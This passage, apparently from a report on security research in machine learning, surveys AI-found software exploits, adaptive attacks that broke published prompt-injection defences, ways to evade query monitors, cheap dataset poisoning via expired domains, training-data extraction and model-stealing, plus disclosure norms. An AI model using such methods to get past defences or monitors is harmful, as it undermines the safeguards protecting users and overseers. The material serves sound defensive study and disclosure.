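The team says it did not train the model specifically for any of this. The skill came with general improvements in writing code and reasoning. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete working attack the next morning.

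Security training still mattered a great deal in this work, but it had become more useful for judging flaws than for finding them. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory errors partly because their long experience with them made the findings quicker to confirm. Outside specialists reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

In October 2026 the team described five attack chains, each combining several steps, against the Chrome and Safari browsers, Android's lock screen, Windows and Linux. According to Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), an unreleased research model found the flaws over a few months. Some of the attacks let an intruder run programs on someone else's machine while the victim did little or nothing. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Builds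 Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* that these were controlled tests, and that in one of them Claude extracted files from a locked Pixel 9 phone. The Chrome attack escaped the browser's sandbox, the protection that the team had switched off for Firefox earlier in the year.

Carlini and Nasr's next paper, written with Marius Fleischer and Alex Matrosov, was Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). It covers flaws that no automatic tool can confirm, because the software breaks its own unwritten rules without crashing or signalling an error. For example, an online shop might let a customer use the same refund twice. The team compared four ways of using language models to find such flaws, and the simplest worked best, as Carlini had found with attacks on neural networks.

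By the autumn of 2026, besides breaking software, the Frontier Red Team had used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source libraries and built a scanner that maintainers could ask to have run on their code.

### Google and OpenAI

Google's Project Zero team has looked for unknown flaws in widely used software since 2014. In 2024 its specialists joined DeepMind researchers on Big Sleep, a project that uses a language model as an agent to search for vulnerabilities. That autumn the agent found a memory flaw in SQLite, a very common database program, and the developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

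Carlini left software security for machine learning and later returned to use AI models in security work, whereas the Project Zero researchers adopted the models without leaving the field. The results overlap. In November 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, code that most servers run when they start up, and Google had found it too, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026). That both companies found the flaw makes it less likely that either was exaggerating, and suggests that someone with worse intentions could also have found it.

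To measure the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Rodriguez's group at DeepMind sorted more than 12,000 real cases that Google's threat intelligence staff had collected into seven typical patterns of attack. It then looked for steps that had been slow or expensive for attackers and that a model might make cheap, and used this analysis to build a benchmark of 50 tasks. The work combines the machine learning practice of scoring models on set tasks with the older security practice of breaking an attack into stages.

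OpenAI's equivalent is Project Daybreak, which it announced in June 2026 with partners who want to find and repair flaws in widely used software. The maintainer of radare2, a free tool for examining compiled programs, tried both companies' systems. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) says that after he fixed everything Daybreak found, Anthropic's scanner produced another 372 reports. He tested them all and found no false alarms. The results show how much one search can miss, though they aren't a fair comparison of the two systems because Anthropic's scanner ran months later.

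Repairing flaws has gone less well than finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated vulnerabilities. Few patches blocked every known route of attack without otherwise changing the program. Some fixed only part of the problem, and others passed the tests without removing the cause. The sample was small, and the researchers chose hard cases. Still, patches that stop little beyond the attack they were tested on closely resemble the defences that Carlini spent eight years breaking.

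### Access to models and its price

*The Attacker Moves Second* had fourteen authors, nine of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. It describes attacks on defences that other people had published, work that Carlini and Wagner used to do at a university with an ordinary image classifier. Few researchers can do this well, and most of those on the paper now worked for companies that sell models.

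Researchers who join these labs gain access to unreleased models. Carlini wanted to influence models before their release, and the Frontier Red Team tests them at that stage. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done the October 2026 work, because the model was unreleased. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, under Project Glasswing, so that they had time to fix their software first. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary, but it also meant that most academics could not repeat the tests. Even released models may be harder for outsiders to study, because Anthropic has said that its measures to block malicious use "will create friction for legitimate research", according to SC Media.

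DeepMind and Anthropic have limited publication for different reasons, and the limits deserve different judgements. DeepMind's reported rules protected its products and reputation, and readers can't tell which results are missing. Anthropic withheld details in April 2026 because over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. It acknowledged that this made some of its claims hard to verify. For several of them, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden document, which can later be used to prove that the document existed and hasn't changed. It also promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Readers can check whether it does so, but the fingerprints don't show whether the withheld flaws are typical of the thousands that Anthropic counts.

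Outside critics have tested those claims, with widely different results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, reviewed 34 of the 45 reports he received through Glasswing and judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. The radare2 maintainer found no false alarms in more than ten times as many. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws, which listed only 217 as fixed, and thinks the evidence doesn't match the company's original story. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at another firm, Alt Security, found dozens of flaws in software built on a standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The researchers did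 not report breaking into Anthropic itself.

The software work gets reasonably good independent criticism because a maintainer can run the program and see whether it crashes, regardless of who reported the flaw or which model found it.

Criticism of the models' own defences depends more on the company. Outsiders can't download the code for a safeguard inside a commercial model and attack it, as they could with most of the broken image defences by 2020. Staff can examine the safeguard thoroughly, and the company may fix what they find before release, which is better for users than a paper a year later. But then the public may never learn that the first version failed, or how the second was tested. The company can also decide that the weakness isn't worth fixing.

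Some researchers still do this work from outside the large laboratories. In October 2025, Tramèr was at ETH Zürich and Ilia Shumailov was at a small firm, AI Sequrity Company. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tests the large laboratories' models, and its findings have led to stronger safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to FAR.AI's Kellin Pelrine. The mixed authorship of the 2025 paper suggests that rival laboratories can also check each other. That depends on employers letting their staff publish a competitor's failures, which DeepMind reportedly did not always do.

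On balance, the move into the laboratories has probably made released models safer, because people who are good at breaking systems could work with people who could still change the design. Limits on publishing mostly hurt researchers with less bargaining power than Carlini. One of the DeepMind scientists who spoke to the *Financial Times* called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and a junior researcher who can't publish their best attack has little to show the next employer.

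## Adaptive attacks and benchmarks compared

Suppose a defended image classifier has a robust accuracy of 70%. A machine learning researcher would see progress over the previous best of, say, 65% and over the roughly 0% an undefended classifier would score. A security researcher would look at the other 30% and ask how many times an attacker can try, since repeated attempts make a success more likely.

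If the attacker tries four images, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. With ten images, that chance rises to 97%.

This assumes that the tries are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. That is roughly true if the attacker picks four unrelated images at random, but not if they have to get one particular image through. Robust accuracy is the share of images that resist the attack, and an image that has resisted it once will usually resist it again, so this attacker's chance stays near 30% however many tries they make. An attacker with a copy of the model does much better than 76%, since they can search in private for an image that works and send only that one.

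The 70% is only an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy under attack, because a better attack might break more images. The benchmark reading suits someone comparing training methods, who needs the same test for each, while the security reading suits someone deciding whether to rely on the classifier. Security researchers also expect a person to study the defence and design an attack for it, whereas ML researchers prefer a program that everyone can run.

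Nasr and colleagues attribute this difference to experience. People have found most of the best attacks on computer systems, but algorithms are better than people at attacking image classifiers, so it was reasonable to hope that an algorithm could do the testing too.

### Public challenges and a joint guide

Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT made an early attempt to combine the two habits in *MNIST Challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which fixed the defence and invited anyone to attack it. The group released the training code and design of an adversarially trained digit classifier, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, but kept the parameters secret. Entrants submitted altered copies of the 10,000 MNIST test images, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

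The best attack on the secret model lowered its accuracy to 92.76%. The group released the parameters that October and started a second leaderboard in November, for attackers with full knowledge. The first entry was the group's own strongest attack, which lowered accuracy to 89.62%. The best entry, from August 2021, lowered it to 88.00%. Outsiders had improved on the group's attack by less than two percentage points in almost four years, which is unusually good evidence for a defence. *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017) used the same format with colour photographs.

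The group hoped that other designers would run similar challenges. Few defences attract that many volunteers, however, and a challenge tests only one model.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 joint guide, was meant to teach designers to attack their own work. Four of its nine authors were at Google Brain, three at MIT and two at Tübingen. The authors included Carlini and Papernot from security, and Goodfellow and Mądry from outside it. The guide shows that average-case testing can miss failures that an attacker would deliberately look for. In its example, a system fails once in a billion uses, so a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

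Much of the guide's advice is security practice explained for ML researchers, beginning with open design. Attackers must also not be able to work out a defence's secrets by querying the system. Designers should try as hard as they can to break their own defence, and running existing attacks with their standard settings isn't enough. Critics must keep their attacks within the limits the defence claimed, or the attacks don't count as breaks.

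The guide also rejects tests against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner ran such a test in 2017 to show that some detectors failed even against such an attacker, and according to the guide, they regretted not making this purpose explicit.

Another recommendation concerns arithmetic. Suppose two attacks each break 30 of 100 images. If they break the same 30, the robust accuracy is 70%. If they break different ones, it is 40%, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works on the image at hand. The evaluator should therefore take the worst result for each image and only then average:

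robust accuracy = (1/N) Σₖ minₐ [attack a fails on image k].

The organizers of the NIPS 2017 competition had averaged over the images first and then picked the most damaging attack, which gives 70% in both cases.

The guide includes a long checklist but warns against following it mindlessly. Its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient", and Mądry's own defence, one of the strongest then known, didn't satisfy all of them. This advice is sensible for an expert but less useful to a reviewer who has only an afternoon to judge a paper.

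### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the guide could test their defences badly. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without expert adjustment, and built one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, and each attack gets only the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

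1. A version of Mądry's many-step gradient attack, using the standard training loss.
2. The same method with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and queries the model up to 5,000 times.

Someone normally has to choose the step size for Mądry's attack, and a bad choice can make a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have increased the loss, or the highest loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.

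The new loss deals with a form of gradient masking. For an image whose correct class is y, it is

−(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where the z are the network's raw scores, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third highest. Suppose the correct class scores 12 and the next two score 9 and 4. The loss is −3/8. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, the loss is still −3/8, so the attack has the same slope to follow. Defensive distillation had inflated scores in just this way. The Carlini-Wagner loss also survived distillation, but because it isn't a ratio, extreme scaling could in principle still defeat it.

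Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. Croce and Hein offered it as a "minimal test" for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack soon became the standard test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used it to rank defences on a public leaderboard, but excluded models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimization problem for each input. These features tend to mask gradients, and no standard attack handles them reliably. RobustBench therefore ranks only defences that a fixed program can evaluate, a restriction that its organizers acknowledge may bias the leaderboard.

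RobustBench evaluates models with AutoAttack, a program that flags its results when they look unreliable. The organizers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and a separate column of the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

The best-known contest on RobustBench uses CIFAR-10 photographs, with each pixel changed by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the leading model among those published up to each year, in years when the lead changed:

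| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The 2018 entry is Mądry's. The current leader was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, and the next four entries each used at least 50 million. In April 2026 the list had no entry newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from June, still listed the 2024 model as the leader. In July, *VanillaBench* (2026) described RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The lack of newer entries could mean that the method is nearing its limit or that researchers have moved on to language models, and the leaderboard isn't enough to tell which. After six years of fairly steady gains, the best model still fails on about a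 quarter of small photographs that people find easy.

The second entry on the list shows why the adaptive column is needed. Its designers added a component called MeanSparse to the leading model, and the result scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that used the 2018 BPDA technique to account for MeanSparse reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without the addition. Another entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone attacked it with examples built on the model it was derived from.

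### Testing the attacks

A standard attack is useful only if its code works. The Cagliari group, which had been plotting accuracy against attack strength since its work on spam, took up this problem in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021). The paper classifies the ways a gradient attack can go wrong, including two that nobody had described before. It proposes six automatic warning signs, with a procedure for fixing the cause of each, and tests them on more than 15 models in three application areas. These checks help designers with some of what the 2019 guide left to their judgement. An attack that fails without triggering a warning sign is better evidence for a defence than one that fails for unknown reasons.

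Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a team that included Biggio and Roli, then ranked the attacks themselves. They collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks and allowed each the same number of calculations on the model. For each image, they noted the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. These results together stand in for an ideal attack. The score of a real attack is

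(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ is the change at which the ideal attack has broken every image, and A and A* are the areas under the accuracy curves for the real and ideal attacks. An attack that always finds the smallest change scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

Only a few attacks came close to 100%, and none reached it on average, which supports AutoAttack's use of several at once. More worryingly, scores depended heavily on who had written the code. One of AutoAttack's methods, adapted to a different measure of distance, scored about 91% on CIFAR-10 in its original version and 26% in a popular library. The library restarted the attack five times by default and used up its allowance of calculations. On ImageNet, the original version of a related attack scored 36% and another library's version scored 96%, apparently because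 their default losses differed. Cinà and colleagues also reported five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

CleverHans, the library that Goodfellow and Papernot had started partly to prevent such differences between versions of the same attack, rarely supplied one of the best versions. Cinà and colleagues used default settings. An expert who adjusted the attacks would probably have seen smaller differences, but the people who most need a standard test use the defaults.

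### "The Attacker Moves Second"

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to fixed tests. They collected jailbreaks and prompt injections that had worked on earlier models and counted how many still worked on a defended one. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. In October 2025 they reported attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had been presented as stopping almost every attack.

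Three of the defences add instructions or markings that remind the model whose orders to follow. Another three train the model on examples of attacks. Four put a separate filter on the model's input or output, and the last two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

All the automated attacks used the same loop. A program proposes some inputs, scores the defended system's responses, keeps the most promising inputs and uses them to propose better ones. For each defence, the team adapted the scoring and chose the search method most likely to work. Gradients are effective on images but were unreliable on text, and the team used them against only one defence. For most of the others, a language model proposed the inputs.

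Eight of the systems they tested used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a benchmark in which an agent meets hidden instructions while doing office tasks:

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
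| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The attacks used a subset of the benchmark's scenarios, while the last column covers all of them.

The other defences did no better. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%, and the team raised it to 96%. Its attacks on Circuit Breakers and StruQ always succeeded. The results varied with the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded against Spotlighting only 47% of the time, but the team expected a longer search to raise that rate.

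Attacks on MELON give a rough measure of how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. On a Llama model, an attacker who knew nothing about this defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one who had read the paper succeeded 95% of the time.

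Several of the broken defences came from researchers who had spent years breaking other people's, so experience as an attacker evidently doesn't guarantee a defence that survives the next attack. David Wagner co-wrote StruQ and MetaSecAlign, and Carlini, his former student, helped lead the team that broke them. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the automated search, also co-wrote StruQ. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson co-wrote Circuit Breakers.

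The team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who broke every system they were given. Participants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries for each. This comparison favours the participants, since hundreds of them were competing with a single run of the search. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

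Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language models is more like computer security than like research on image classifiers. They recommend that designers spend time attacking their own defence by hand and make it easy for others to try. They also warn against trusting automatic scoring. Their attack programs sometimes earned a high score without achieving anything, so the team had to check successful attacks itself.

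### Stronger attackers in 2026

Later work supports the main finding but shows how much the results of an adaptive test depend on the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared existing defences on a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Its adaptive attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time, well below the rates Nasr and colleagues reached. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the gap, but a reader who saw only the newer figures would think better of all three defences.

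In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence directly. Alexey Kurakin, who had organized the NIPS competition and co-written the 2019 guide, was by then at Google DeepMind. The team built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make a target agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. Sixteen AI agents, working in pairs and sharing notes, searched for an input that would make the target take that action.

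Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when a weaker model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ran the attack with a limit of 150 queries. It resisted in 87 when Argon itself ran the attack with the same limit, and in 66 when Argon had 320 queries. Only the attack changed, so a figure for a model's robustness means little without a description of the attack. Three leading open models resisted the strongest attack in only one scenario each.

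The team had switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model, and a model is less likely to refuse a harmless goal. The figures are therefore better evidence about whether models can be misdirected than about the danger to users of Google's products.

In the November paper's updated comparison with human attackers, attacks that people had devised in Gray Swan's arena worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Because the test used old attacks on new models, it doesn't show that skilled people would fail if they devised new attacks. But the result suggests that a collection of human attacks goes out of date as quickly as any other benchmark.

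Comparing adaptive attacks proved difficult because most researchers don't release their attack programs, for fear of misuse. Outsiders who want to repeat the strongest tests have to rebuild the programs themselves. The only reproducible public attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios on an older Gemini model with its external protections on, while the team's own method broke 6 with few queries.

### Whether the standard is too high

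Benchmarks and adaptive attacks each have a weakness that the other was meant to avoid. Designers can score well on a benchmark by tuning their defence to the attacks it contains. Attackers can overfit too, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some new attacks did well on Mądry's public models only because researchers had practised on those models so much. An adaptive test avoids this overfitting but takes far more work. According to the 2019 guide, the team that examined the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. If such a test fails to break a defence, a reader also can't easily tell whether the defence is strong or the tester gave up too soon.

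Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that this uncertainty has made reviewers unreasonable. They say reviewers expect a defence to protect an isolated model almost perfectly against both known and future attacks. Reviewers also suspect inadequate testing even when they have no evidence of it, and authors can't run enough new experiments in the few weeks allowed for a reply. As a result, they argue, researchers lose interest in building defences.

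They think reviewers treat attacks much more leniently. One of their examples is a 2023 USENIX Security paper about a hospital employee who wants to read a patient's records without alerting a model that looks for suspicious access. The employee has full knowledge of the model and, in the harder version of the attack, knows about 30% of the week's access records, or nearly 25,000. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. They point out that someone with that much access to the hospital's computers could probably avoid the model altogether.

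They propose defending the whole system. Most attacks send a model many similar inputs in quick succession, which a service could detect. A gradient attack on an adversarially trained image classifier succeeded in all 100 trials. It succeeded in 7 when a simple monitor compared each query with the previous 50.

In the same experiments, an attacker who mixed in enough harmless queries to push earlier ones out of the monitor's memory almost always succeeded, though this took more queries. A monitor also can't detect a search for attacks run on a copy of the model, which is how Kolter and Fredrikson's team found its jailbreak strings.

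The complaint about attacks is well supported and agrees with what Hyrum Anderson and his co-authors found in industry. The complaint about reviewers is harder to assess because it rests on the authors' impressions rather than a count of rejected papers. IEEE S&P accepted defences with impossible results in both 2023 and 2024, so some reviewers were plainly not strict enough. The 2019 guide says that designers should state which attacker they mean to stop and that critics should judge the defence against that statement, so a defence need not be perfect. A paper that claimed only to make attacks require ten times the resources would meet the guide's standard if it measured the increase properly.

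The main disagreement is over whether reviewers should value such a claim, and both sides can cite security tradition. Nasr and colleagues follow cryptography, where breaking a defence must take more computing power than any attacker could have. They don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can defeat it in a day. Eykholt and colleagues follow network operators, who expect some defences to fail and want each one to delay attackers long enough for the others to work. The cryptographic standard makes sense for a claim that a model is robust, but a company deciding what to install may find a filter that stops careless attackers worth having, provided it doesn't block too much legitimate work.

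Research on AI agents has moved towards protecting the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups against an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. The only one that did not leak, in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. Checking for leaks is easier than most defence tasks, since the code was presumably given the secrets to look for.

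A more ambitious design makes the agent plan its actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. The program's structure provides the protection, so the model doesn't have to recognize an attack, but the design works only for tasks the agent can plan without first reading the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Carlini and Tramèr had helped develop one of these defences, CaMeL.

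## Disclosure practice compared

Security researchers had spent decades arguing about when to disclose a flaw, and to whom, before anyone attacked a neural network. Those who moved into machine learning brought a disclosure routine they had developed for software, and it suits some flaws in models much better than others.

### The routine for software

Coordinated disclosure of a software flaw usually works as follows:

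1. The finder privately sends the people who maintain the software a description of the flaw and a way to reproduce it.
2. The maintainers check whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. They have a fixed time to deal with it, often 90 days.
3. The maintainers write a patch and release it to users.
4. The finder publishes the details. The flaw usually gets a public identifier, such as a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

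If the disclosure deadline passes before there is a patch, the finder normally publishes anyway, which can leave users exposed. In 2015 Google published a flaw under its rigid 90-day policy, which set off a dispute with Microsoft, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Later policies often allow some flexibility. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days for flaws that its own models find, can add 14 days if they are close to a fix, and may change the deadline in extenuating circumstances.

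### Why models fit it badly

In July 2022, security staff, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials met at a workshop to discuss whether these procedures would work for AI. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar helped organize it, and Mikel Rodriguez co-wrote the resulting report. Siva Kumar and his Microsoft colleagues had already warned in 2020 that retraining a model to remove a flaw can make it worse at its ordinary tasks. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) adds that retraining can be expensive and that sometimes no patch is possible. A company may then leave a system online with a known flaw and try to limit the damage.

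It can also be unclear what counts as a flaw. Someone who wears sunglasses may confuse a face recognition system without meaning to attack it. A flaw in one version of a model may be missing from the next, or from a copy that a customer has trained further.

Researchers also do not always know whom to tell about a flaw. A jailbreak may work on models from several companies, and many laboratories may have trained on the same faulty dataset. If the flaw is in a defence that exists only in a research paper, there may be no users to protect.

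Three disclosures from 2023 and 2024 show how much of the routine for disclosing software vulnerabilities carries over to machine learning. Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Jagielski, both trained in security, worked on all three.

### Expired domains, 2023

The largest collections of captioned images are too big to distribute as files, and copyright is a further obstacle, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions. Each user then downloads the images. Some of the domain names later expire, and anyone can buy one and put a different image at the old address.

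Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. Earlier research had found that this was enough for some poisoning attacks. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets in the study.

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, so that a user's software could reject any image that had changed. The maintainers of six datasets did so. The researchers also wrote the patch that the most popular downloading program needed to check the fingerprints. They warned Wikipedia about another attack, in which someone vandalizes an article just before a scheduled copy of the site is made, leaving moderators too little time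 to undo the edit.

The routine worked fairly well here because the weakness was in how people distributed the data, which the maintainers could change without changing a model. But the fix, a fingerprint check, also rejects images that a website has merely resized, and it did not protect models that companies had already trained.

The choice of target was deliberate. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, Carlini says that researchers had long studied imaginary attackers because few people used machine learning for anything important. Once people did, he wanted to write papers that would interest the audience at Black Hat, an industry security conference. Whenever a new system appeared, he checked it against a list of about ten things that could go wrong, and usually none of them applied.

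### Training data from ChatGPT, 2023

While working on another experiment, Milad Nasr found that a simple but odd instruction made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot. It then produced mostly nonsense, but Carlini recalls that perhaps 2% of the time it repeated text from its training data.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) needed evidence that the extracted text wasn't just a plausible imitation of training data. Carlini searched about ten terabytes of web text for matches of at least 50 consecutive words. Some matches ran to several hundred words, which would be almost impossible by chance.

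The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023, and OpenAI blocked it. They published on 28 November, 90 days later. When journalists then tried the instruction, ChatGPT refused it, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But the reporter for The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* could still get results from the same family of models through Microsoft's cloud service, so telling OpenAI had not protected every service that offered the models.

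The fix also left the memorized text in the model. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's summary, explains that training the model to chat had hidden how much it had memorized, so standard tests made it look safe. Within 90 days, OpenAI could block one way of extracting the text, but removing it would probably have meant training a new model.

### Part of a production model, 2024

A language model chooses its next word by giving a score to every word, or part of a word, in its vocabulary. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers:

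scores = W · g(p),

where p is the user's text, g(p) is the list of h internal numbers, and W is the model's last layer, a table with h columns and a row for each item in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 items, while h is typically a few thousand. However many different texts a user sends, the resulting lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways. An outsider who recovers enough of these lists can therefore work out h, and then W itself, apart from a change of coordinates that makes no difference to the scores.

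In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack recovers only that layer, and Carlini says he doesn't know how to extend it to the others.

This time the researchers asked permission first. According to Carlini, Google's lawyers would not let him extract part of a competitor's model unless the competitor agreed. OpenAI agreed on condition that the team delete what it extracted, and the two companies' lawyers put this in writing. After the experiment, the team told every service it knew to be vulnerable, including one or two that it has never named, and gave each a 90-day disclosure period.

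OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped showing customers probabilities while they used a feature that adjusts them. Some customers complained, but Carlini was pleased that a company had made a product less useful because of an attack. He argued that security research had changed the design of processors and databases, whereas GPT-4 would have been the same if nobody had studied adversarial examples.

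This flaw was the closest of the three to an ordinary software flaw, because it depended on an interface feature that each company could restrict without retraining anything.

### Jailbreaks and broken defences

Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and their colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their jailbreak strings before publishing them in 2023. The companies could block those particular strings, but anyone with an open model could repeat the search and find others. The researchers published the method anyway, arguing that it was simple, resembled earlier work and was within reach of any determined team. Advance notice gave the companies time to prepare, but there was no patch to install, so a full 90-day wait would probably have achieved little more.

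Researchers who break an academic defence usually publish as soon as they are ready. Most of these defences have no users, and a quick correction keeps other researchers from building on a false result. Carlini and his co-authors contacted the designers of the thirteen defences they broke in 2020 to check the results, but did not give them time to repair the defences.

That reasoning no longer holds once people use the defence. Two of the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated in 2025, Protect AI's and Google's Model Armor, came from companies rather than universities. A working attack on such a filter is closer to a software flaw, even if it appears in the same kind of paper.

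### Rules for reporting flaws

A researcher who wants to follow the disclosure routine may not know where to send a report, or may fear the response. Companies' terms of use often forbid what testing requires, so the researcher could lose an account or face legal action.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) draws on specialists in security, machine learning and law, and proposes three remedies. The first is a standard form for reporting flaws, along with rules for how researchers conduct tests. The second is for companies to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish people who follow the rules (a "safe harbour"). The third is a shared system that passes each report to every company it may affect, which would help with jailbreaks that work on several models.

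Musser and colleagues had been more cautious about the law. Participants in their workshop saw no need to amend anti-hacking laws for attacks on AI, but asked American agencies to clarify how existing rules applied. The two positions are compatible because a company can offer a safe harbour without a new law, although its promise binds only that company.

Companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic says it pays for reports of flaws in its models through private bug bounty programmes and lets any user report a jailbreak by email. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* also argues that AI developers should tell one another about serious risks and how to reduce them. That would help with shared flaws but would not protect outside researchers.

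In its bug bounty terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to disclose nothing until it gives written permission, which it says prevents harm to its services, its customers and others. Waiting is reasonable while a flaw is still dangerous, but these terms let the company decide when the wait ends. Its policy for flaws in other people's software starts with a 90-day limit. Model flaws can take longer to fix, which may justify a longer limit but doesn't explain why the company alone should set it.

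Other limits on disclosure protect commercial interests as well as users. Developers often cite both competition and safety as reasons to keep a model's design secret. Carlini's dispute with Google DeepMind was over approval to publish. Companies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that the companies could share more of what they learned.

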